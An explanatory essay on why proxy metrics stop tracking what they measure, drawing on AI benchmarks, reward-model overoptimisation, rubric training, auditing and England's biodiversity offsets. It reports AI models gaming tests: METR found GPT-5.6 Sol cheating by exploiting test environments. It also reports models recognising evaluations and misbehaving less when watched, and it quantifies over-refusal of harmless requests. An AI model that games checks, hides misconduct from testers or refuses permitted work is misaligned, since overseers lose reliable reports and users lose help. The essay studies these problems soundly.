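LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores can gain four places without improving anything. Judging by the published intervals, the 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real preference among voters.

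The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 in its main text. LMArena replies that such numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

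A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for the effect of luck alone. If a model receives 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, its score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical copies would then score about 14 points too high on average. The effect is larger with fewer votes. The intervals for Cohere's models imply standard errors of 10 points or more. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

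If old and new votes count equally, votes from new visitors after a model's release reduce the bias rather slowly, although LMArena says they remove it quickly. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones reduces a bias of 11 points to about 7, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 30,000 new votes. If more than 10 models had gone through private testing in parallel, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. In this example, the label could be removed while a bias of about 7 points remained.

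When the versions really differ, testing them can help a developer find its best model. LMArena argues that this is a good thing, and it is, provided that Arena voters like what other users need. An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. The result shows that a model can improve greatly on one style of prompt and very little elsewhere. It doesn't show how much the Arena score itself would rise because, as LMArena points out, ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model.

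LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many versions as its capacity allows. But even under equal rules, private testing benefits the developers with the most versions to test.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A score can also become misleading when nobody has tried to raise it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in public software projects. A model receives the old code and a description of the fault, then writes a fix, which automated tests accept or reject. OpenAI helped create this set and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

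OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details missing from the description. For example, one set of tests failed any fix without a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

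OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could solve any of these without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent, which would leave little room for real progress. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept bad work.

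The audit also found that some answers had leaked. OpenAI probed its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and for some problems each model could reproduce specific details of the description or the official fix, sometimes word for word. The leaks make the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that saw the official fix in training may reproduce the name get_annotation, which a programmer who has never seen the fix has no reason to choose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

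None of this shows deliberate gaming. The official fixes are in public code that many developers use for training, and OpenAI doesn't accuse anyone of including them to raise a score. A rule against cheating therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents and a researcher examined the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of all the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its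 recommendation.

The faults in SWE-bench Pro can lower or raise a model's score. Some tests reject correct fixes, as in the older set, but others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers found tests that were too lenient in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. If 30 per cent of tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70 per cent. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it would also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either by meeting requirements it hadn't been told about or because the tests were too lenient. OpenAI also found some leaked answers in this set, but they were much rarer than in the older set.

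### Training a model against a score

After a language model's initial training, developers usually adjust its behaviour using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict these judgements, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores more highly. This score is a proxy metric for what people want, and training optimises for it much more intensely than schools or hospitals optimise for their place in a league table.

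Researchers would ideally have people judge the answers throughout training to see what that pressure does, but this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and recorded how the gold model scored them.

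They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. The gain in gold score followed simple formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

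Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β how quickly the proxy's errors overtake that benefit. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The table applies the best-of-n formula with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

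| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, the gain is greatest when choosing from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from 60,000 is slightly worse than choosing from 100. Losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n is fairly safe in practice. Reinforcement learning can move a model much farther from where it started.

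The team proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of human judges. If people prefer an answer that only looks right, a gold model trained on their choices will make the same mistake, and the experiment can't detect it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The gold and proxy models also had the same basic design, so they may have shared some errors, which would make the proxy look more robust than it is.

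Later studies have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

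Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further a developer can usefully optimise after collecting more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the one in the original study. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could achieve. In their theory, that peak grows roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent.

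The measured peaks fitted a curve of this shape well. For the smallest proxy, though, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation compared with 99.2 per cent for the first curve. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this finding with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

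### What two equally accurate proxies taught

The gold score does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models with a penalty for moving too far from their starting point, which the original study had mostly left out. The gold score levelled off and hardly declined, while the proxy score went on rising. To measure the difference, they calculated

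unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score ÷ gain in proxy score)

By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9, even though the models had not become worse by the gold standard.

Large changes in behaviour also did not show up in the average gold score. The team used two reward models, one built from Alibaba's Qwen model and one from Meta's Llama. Each agreed with the gold standard on 79.8 per cent of new comparisons. The team then asked the trained language models 300 factual questions and roughly 300 questions about made-up studies, laws, novels and other things.

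| Language model | Reward model used in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so both language models learned to invent details. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, so both language models learned to avoid answering and to explain how to look something up. The two proxies were equally accurate but caused nearly opposite faults, and a developer could not have predicted either fault from the accuracy figure.

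Neither reward model penalised answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold standard did. But neither gave such answers much extra credit, and the trained models became no more likely to produce them. Wang and colleagues conclude that training reinforces errors that a proxy rewards, but not errors that it merely fails to penalise. Their models had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and their gold standard was again a pair of reward models, though language models from unrelated families agreed with it on about 86 per cent of comparisons.

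### Checklists as training targets

Some developers now train models on *rubrics*, which are weighted checklists and therefore composite indices. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, which, leaving aside penalties, is

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

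Suppose a user reports crushing chest pain. Advice to call an ambulance has a weight of 5, and five easier criteria, such as listing possible causes and using a sympathetic tone, have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets all five easy criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 0.5, the same as an answer that says only "Call an ambulance now." Good marks on the easy criteria make up for the dangerous omission, so training can raise the score by improving whatever is easiest to satisfy.

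A rubric can also omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, then had three leading language models compare its answers with the original model's. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. If the two figures cover the same prompts, the judges' preference changed on at least 64 per cent of them.

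The judges had applied the rubric correctly, so better judges would not have solved the problem. The paper attributes such failures to qualities that a rubric doesn't list, such as factual precision, relevance and brevity. The result is strong evidence that the rubric score no longer tracked overall quality, though language models judged both and nobody measured patient outcomes.

Judges can make mistakes too. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high mark on a criterion for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing altogether. A model trained on such marks could learn to recommend "appropriate precautions" without naming any.

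### Systems that interfere with the test

In all these experiments, the language model changed what it wrote but did not alter the scoring system. An AI agent that can run programs and open files may also be able to interfere with the test. METR, whose time horizon metric estimates the length of task a model can complete, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

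METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, each for a success rate of 50 per cent.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the tasks it cheated on are left out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is even more sensitive to this choice because it depends heavily on a few long tasks.

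Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures, METR's standard method, assumes that it would have failed every time, while counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

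For these reasons, METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model. METR still judged, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion, placing Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

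OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A subtler problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment and found that it was substantially aware of its situation. Evaluation awareness matters most for tests of conduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, testers will see misconduct in 4 per cent of them. If a later version recognises 80 per cent, they will see misconduct in only 1 per cent, a fourfold improvement in the score even though the model treats its users the same way.

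METR found Sol's fairly open misconduct reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less in tests, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders can't determine whether that has happened with a test before release, because they would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

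### Optimising a score for harm

A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, so safety scores such as Artificial Analysis' Safety Index also count refusals of harmless requests, or *over-refusal*. Somebody then has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its developer compares two settings.

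| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 99% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful answers given | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused, number | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Average of the two success rates | 94.5% | 97% |

The strict setting prevents 90 harmful answers but adds 39,960 needless refusals, or 444 for each harmful answer prevented. It still scores better on the average of the two rates, because weighting the rates equally counts one harmful answer as heavily as 999 needless refusals. That may be far too little weight for answers that help people make weapons and far too much for rude jokes. The formula looks neutral only because it omits the numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

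Wang and colleagues' results show how severe such a trade-off can become in training. Their Llama model, trained against the Llama reward model, invented details in response to 30 per cent of the trick questions, down from 95 per cent. But it also left 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered. An index that scored only fabrication would have shown a large reduction in harm. The figures illustrate the same danger as over-refusal, although they don't measure it in the usual sense because the questions were not requests for dangerous help.

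A harm score might also improve without anyone becoming safer if a judge gives vacuous credit, for example by rewarding any answer that contains safety advice. A model could then raise its score by adding a warning to a dangerous answer, or by giving a distressed user a helpline number instead of a useful reply.

These studies are indirect evidence about composite harm indices. Gao, Aouad and Wang optimised scores for the general quality of answers, and the medical rubric also measured quality. None of the studies trained a model against a weighted index of harms and then checked what happened to the model's users. The results make it likely that optimising such an index would improve the score faster than it reduced the harm, but they can't show how much faster, or whether the harm would eventually increase.

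In a direct experiment, researchers could train several copies of a model against the same harm index, each for a different length of time. They would then assign the copies to users at random and compare each copy's score with what its users, and people close to them, reported months later. For grave harms, where exposing real users would be unethical, specialists could instead judge each copy's answers without seeing its score.

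## Which safeguards keep a proxy informative under pressure?

A good average can hide a dangerous fault, an assessor can enter false figures, and a developer can keep trying versions until one happens to score well. These failures need different remedies. Fines for false figures don't address an accurate average that hides a fault. A minimum standard can catch that fault, but only if the figures behind it are true.

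### Minimum standards for grave harms

In an index that adds its indicators, small gains can make up for a grave failure. Suppose a regulator licenses any chatbot that handles at least 85 per cent of test conversations safely, averaged over four subjects. A chatbot could then pass despite doing badly on one subject, if it did well enough on the other three. A *minimum standard* prevents this by setting a score that a system must reach on a given indicator, whatever its total.

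| Subject | Chatbot P | Chatbot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 98% | 88% |
| Privacy | 97% | 86% |
| Medical advice | 96% | 87% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 87% |
| **Average** | **88%** | **87%** |

Both pass, and P scores higher, although it mishandles 39 of every 100 conversations about suicide. With a minimum score of 80 per cent on that subject, only Q would pass.

Giving suicide more weight would not have the same effect. With 40 per cent of the weight on suicide and 20 per cent on each of the other subjects, P's average falls to 82.6 per cent and P fails. But P would pass again after raising its suicide score to only 67 per cent, because its other scores would still offset the low one.

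If the regulator applied the 80 per cent minimum to all four subjects, it would have a worst-score rule, since only the lowest result would matter. That rule rejects more good systems by accident. A chatbot that deserves to pass eight minimum standards, but has a 5 per cent chance of failing each through bad luck, will fail at least one of them 34 per cent of the time. Retests would help it pass, but they also help bad systems. A bad system with a 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt by luck has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The regulator should therefore pool the results of all attempts instead of accepting the best.

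A minimum standard gives no one a reason to exceed it. A regulator can therefore set minimum standards only for harms that no benefit should excuse, and use an index to compare the systems that meet them.

England's biodiversity scheme works partly like this. Its trading rules limit what can replace a lost habitat, even when the units balance. Defra sets these rules for habitats measured by area:

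| Distinctiveness of the lost habitat | Permitted replacement |
|---|---|
| Low | Any habitat of the same or a higher band |
| Medium | A medium-band habitat of the same broad type, such as grassland, or any habitat of a higher band |
| High | The same habitat type |
| Very high | The same type if possible, with compensation agreed case by case |

The hectare of deciduous woodland in the earlier example is a high-distinctiveness habitat worth 12 units, and the developer must provide 13.2 units. If any habitat counted, about 1.6 hectares of new meadow would be enough, at 8.4 units a hectare. Under the trading rules, the first 12 units must come from the same kind of woodland, which takes about 8.6 hectares at 1.4 units a hectare. The rules apply only up to the point of no net loss, so the last 1.2 units can come from meadow.

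Defra allows no exchange for habitats it classes as irreplaceable, such as ancient woodland and veteran trees. It excludes damage to them from the calculation. Developers must instead agree compensation with the planning authority, and *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain* does not allow them to use the credits that the government sells as a last resort.

These protections reduce consistency somewhat. Outsiders can't recalculate a negotiated settlement as they can a unit score. Defra also lets authorities set aside the trading rules in "exceptional ecological circumstances", such as restoring a river's old course. That avoids blocking good projects, but someone has to judge which projects are exceptional.

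The rules also share the index's faults because they depend on the same habitat labels, and a minimum standard protects only what its indicator detects. Duffus and colleagues point out that the scheme strongly discourages damage to lowland meadows but not to low-scoring sites, some of which were rich in invertebrates.

### Audits and penalties for false inputs

Suppose a false report gains its author *g*, an audit detects it with probability *p*, and detection costs the author *F*. An author who cares only about the average outcome will be honest if

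pF > g

Here *F* is everything the author loses, including any gain they have to give back. If the author only has to correct the figure, *F* equals *g*, so *pF* is less than *g* unless auditors catch every false report. Requiring only a correction therefore doesn't deter an author who reasons this way.

In the earlier example of two hectares of poor grassland, recording neutral grassland as modified cuts what the developer owes from 8.8 units to 4.4. At an invented price of £25,000 per unit, the developer saves £110,000. The table shows the penalty needed to deter this misrecording under three arrangements.

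| Who checks | Sites checked | Errors spotted | Spotted errors reported | p | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, at random | 5% | 80% | All | 0.04 | £2.75 million |
| Council, at random | 25% | 80% | All | 0.20 | £550,000 |
| Auditor chosen by the developer | 100% | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | £1.4 million |

An independent auditor who visits a quarter of the sites is a stronger deterrent than a dependent auditor who visits them all. The dependent auditor in the last row sees most of the errors but expects to lose the client by reporting them. Suppose that client is worth £100,000 in future fees, and a second inspector rechecks 2 per cent of audits and imposes a £1 million penalty. The auditor's expected loss from the penalty is £20,000, so not reporting the errors is still more profitable. Even honest auditors vary in how strictly they read a checklist, and a developer who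 can choose among them can hire the most lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

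English councils are closer to the last row of the table. According to the Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025), they rely on ecologists whom developers employ to assess sites before building. The government had committed about £62,000 per council for the new system, but in a 2022 survey only 4 per cent of councils said they had adequate resources for it. When the Royal Society wrote its report, a quarter of councils had no access to ecological expertise.

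In practice, large penalties are a poor substitute for frequent audits. A company with £300,000 in assets can't pay a £2.75 million fine, so deterring it from a £110,000 fraud would require a detection rate of at least 37 per cent. Heavy fines also punish people for honest mistakes, which are common when specialists disagree about habitat types. A council could look for a pattern across many surveys. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, 30 or more of a consultant's 40 disputed judgements would favour the client in about one in a thousand cases. But ecologists tend to underrate good grassland, so it would be fairer to compare the consultant with others assessing similar land.

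### Who audits the AI companies?

Illinois will require developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo annual independent audits. The state's governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*), and the audits begin in 2028, so there are no results yet. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes them as audits of safety practices. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company followed its procedures without finding out how much harm its products did.

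Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two California laws signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. Auditors covered by the laws must register from 2029, although an executive order has brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. They may not check their own earlier work or have a financial or business interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity. An audit can reduce a company's legal liability, which gives the company a reason to commission one but also to prefer a lenient auditor. The independence rules address part of that danger, but the company still chooses whom to hire.

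In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both programs have started, but on different terms.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models were off limits. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators in another tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

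Financial ties between AI developers and their evaluators are a further complication. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. For example, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this, while METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

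Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, and that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet the original commitment.

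The terms affect the probability *p* in two ways. Wider access makes an evaluator more likely to find a problem, and the right to publish makes others more likely to hear about it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger on both access and publication. But in both schemes the company chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement, so neither is as independent as the random assignment in Gujarat.

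A reviewer that depends on a company for access can still criticise it publicly. METR (2026) publicly concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey behind it had a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. This example can't show what other reviewers have left out.

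Time also limits investigations. METR and another research group had six days on site to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Fresh tests and replaced indicators

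Even when nobody games the metric, the highest of many scores can mislead. In the earlier calculation, the best of 1,000 candidates scored 4.6 on average, twice its true merit. On a *held-out test*, one that nobody used to build or choose the system, it would average 2.3 if the errors were independent, because the luck that helped it win would not carry over.

A held-out test offers less protection each time someone uses it to make a choice. If a company publishes only the best of many held-out results, the published score partly reflects luck, as could happen with private testing on Chatbot Arena. The tester can prevent this by allowing only one submission or by publishing every result.

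New questions expose a system that has memorised the old answers. Suppose a regulator draws 40 scenarios at random each year from a bank of 400. A developer that fixed its system's responses to last year's 40 alone would expect to see only four of them again, so it would do better to fix the underlying fault, unless it obtained the whole bank.

A held-out test can't correct a fault in the scoring. If a developer has trained its chatbot to phrase bad advice in words that a detector misses, the detector will miss that advice in new conversations too. The regulator then has to replace the indicator itself.

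Duffus and colleagues suggest choosing signs of grassland quality that reflect the needs of a wider range of animals. They would also give credit for a site's age and its connections to other habitats, since some invertebrates take a long time to reach new sites. An earlier version of the metric had a multiplier for connectivity, but Natural England removed it because users found it hard to apply. A replacement indicator that is better in principle can still fail if surveyors can't score it consistently.

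Replacing a checklist can also penalize people who followed it honestly. Developers and landowners in England agree to maintain a habitat for at least 30 years, and a landowner who has spent ten years growing a meadow to meet one checklist could lose units under the next. Applying the new checklist only to new projects would be fairer to the landowner, but existing sites would still be assessed with any faults in the old one.

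### Watching the gap between proxy and criterion

The regulator needs a way to tell when a proxy is no longer informative. It can take a criterion measure from a random sample and ensure that no one's pay, ranking or licence conditions depend on the result. If people are gaming the proxy, the proxy should improve faster than the criterion measure.

The companion chatbot discussed earlier might draw users away from their friends. In this invented example, the company earns a reward for reducing the rate of isolation that its detector estimates. Every six months, independent researchers also interview 2,000 randomly chosen users.

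| Survey | Detector's estimate | Interviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 2.6 points |

A constant gap of one point would mean only that the detector misses some cases. In the first six months, both rates fell equally, so the improvement the detector measured looks real. Between the second survey and the fourth, the detector's estimate fell by 2 points while the rate from the interviews fell by only 0.4, so the interviews did not support about 80 per cent of the apparent improvement.

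The warning takes time to become clear. With 2,000 interviews, the growth in the gap at the third survey is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. By the fourth, the growth since the first survey is about 2.3 standard errors. A sample of 2,000 interviews would usually include no cases of a harm that affects one user in 10,000, so the regulator would need a different criterion for such a harm, such as specialists' judgements of a sample of conversations.

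A widening gap between the detector's results and the interviews doesn't prove gaming. The chatbot may have attracted a new group of users whose distress the detector misses, or isolation may outlast the conversations that caused it. The first response should be to investigate and, if necessary, repair the detector. If the company automatically lost money whenever the gap widened, it would have a reason to influence the interviews, so the researchers should choose the sample themselves and not depend on the company for their fees. Some gaming would still go undetected. For example, if users told the interviewers only what they told the chatbot, both measures could miss the same harm and the gap would stay narrow.

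Species surveys could provide the same kind of check on the biodiversity metric, and Duffus and colleagues recommend using them beside it. Ecologists could count ground beetle species on a random sample of the land where developers pay for new habitat, and on similar fields that nobody is improving. Landowners would still sell units based only on habitat scores. If the units rose as planned but the number of beetle species grew no faster than on the other fields, the higher scores would not reflect a gain in beetle species.

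Such surveys are expensive. For their 22 parcels in 2023, Duffus and colleagues collected 252 trap catches over three months, and DNA analysis could identify the species for only about half of the distinct sequence groups. The catches also varied so much from month to month that a single visit would not be enough. Surveying a sample of sites would cost far less than surveying every development, and would still show whether the exchange rates worked on average. It wouldn't protect a particular field that the metric undervalued, which is why Duffus and colleagues also want planners to have species data when they judge individual sites. In 2025, the researchers noted that the government was proposing to collect less of this data to speed up planning.

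### Secrecy, revision and the number of indicators

Held-out tests are harder to challenge because they are secret. If a regulator refuses a company a licence because of questions that nobody else may see, the company can't show that the questions were faulty. This objection is serious because OpenAI found faulty tests in both of the coding benchmarks it audited, and it could find them only because it had the tests.

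As a compromise, a regulator could publish its definitions, weights, pass marks and some sample questions but keep the actual test questions secret. Learner drivers similarly know which skills the examiner will check but not which hazards they will meet. An independent panel could inspect the secret questions, and the regulator could publish each set after its last use so that companies could appeal against past results. It would have to pay for new questions each time it published a set.

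Revision makes old and new scores hard to compare. Defra has updated its guide to the biodiversity metric four times since the first draft in November 2023. Some changes are small but affect results. *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides version history* records a correction to the trading rules between hedgerow and area habitats and another to a formula that could lower a habitat's condition when someone enhanced it. Fixing errors like these is worth the loss of comparability.

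A regulator that revises a proxy can keep old and new scores largely comparable by scoring the same systems or sites under both versions for a while, as with the old and new detectors discussed earlier. It can also keep the original observations, such as each answer on a habitat checklist, and recalculate old scores with the new formula. Recalculation fails when a new indicator needs something that earlier surveyors didn't record, so it helps to collect a few observations that the current formula doesn't use.

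Whether adding indicators makes a proxy easier to game depends on how they are combined. Suppose each indicator has an independent 30 per cent chance of having an easy trick that raises it. With five indicators, the chance that at least one has such a trick is 83 per cent. But if a system must pass a minimum on every indicator, a developer that relies on tricks alone needs one for each, and the chance that all five have one is only about one in 400. In an equally weighted average of the five, each trick affects a fifth of the total. The share that developers can game is therefore 30 per cent on average, and adding indicators doesn't change it.

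Extra indicators help most when the scoring rule limits how far a good score on one can offset a bad score on another, and when each has to be gamed in a different way. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it could raise all five laboratory test scores at once. Adding one measure from ordinary use could protect against this much more than five more laboratory tests would.

### One index or several measures?

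The case for a single index is strongest when someone has to make many similar decisions. A council that handles hundreds of planning applications needs a rule that treats developers alike, and developers need to know in advance what they owe. An index also limits selective reporting. If a company publishes 20 independent measures and nothing has changed, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show an improvement large enough to occur by luck only 5 per cent of the time. The company can then highlight that one. If it has to use an index fixed in advance, it has only one result to report.

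When measures are reported separately and someone finds a trick for one of them, the others remain informative, and a reader can see that one has moved away from the rest. In an index, the same trick raises the total, and the reader may not know why.

The Royal Society doubts that any single measure can represent biodiversity effectively. It contrasts the habitat metric with England's separate scheme for water pollution, which requires developers to offset each kilogram of nitrogen they add to a river catchment by removing another. This exchange is easier to verify because it needs no judgement about how many poor fields equal a good one. But it is less directly about wildlife, because a river that pollution has pushed past a tipping point may not recover when the nitrogen is gone.

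The government has also helped develop a tool that assesses 18 benefits people get from nature, such as flood control and recreation, for use alongside the habitat metric. When the Royal Society described it, the tool was still a trial version and developers did not have to use it, so they had little reason to change a plan that scored well on the habitat metric but badly on flood control.

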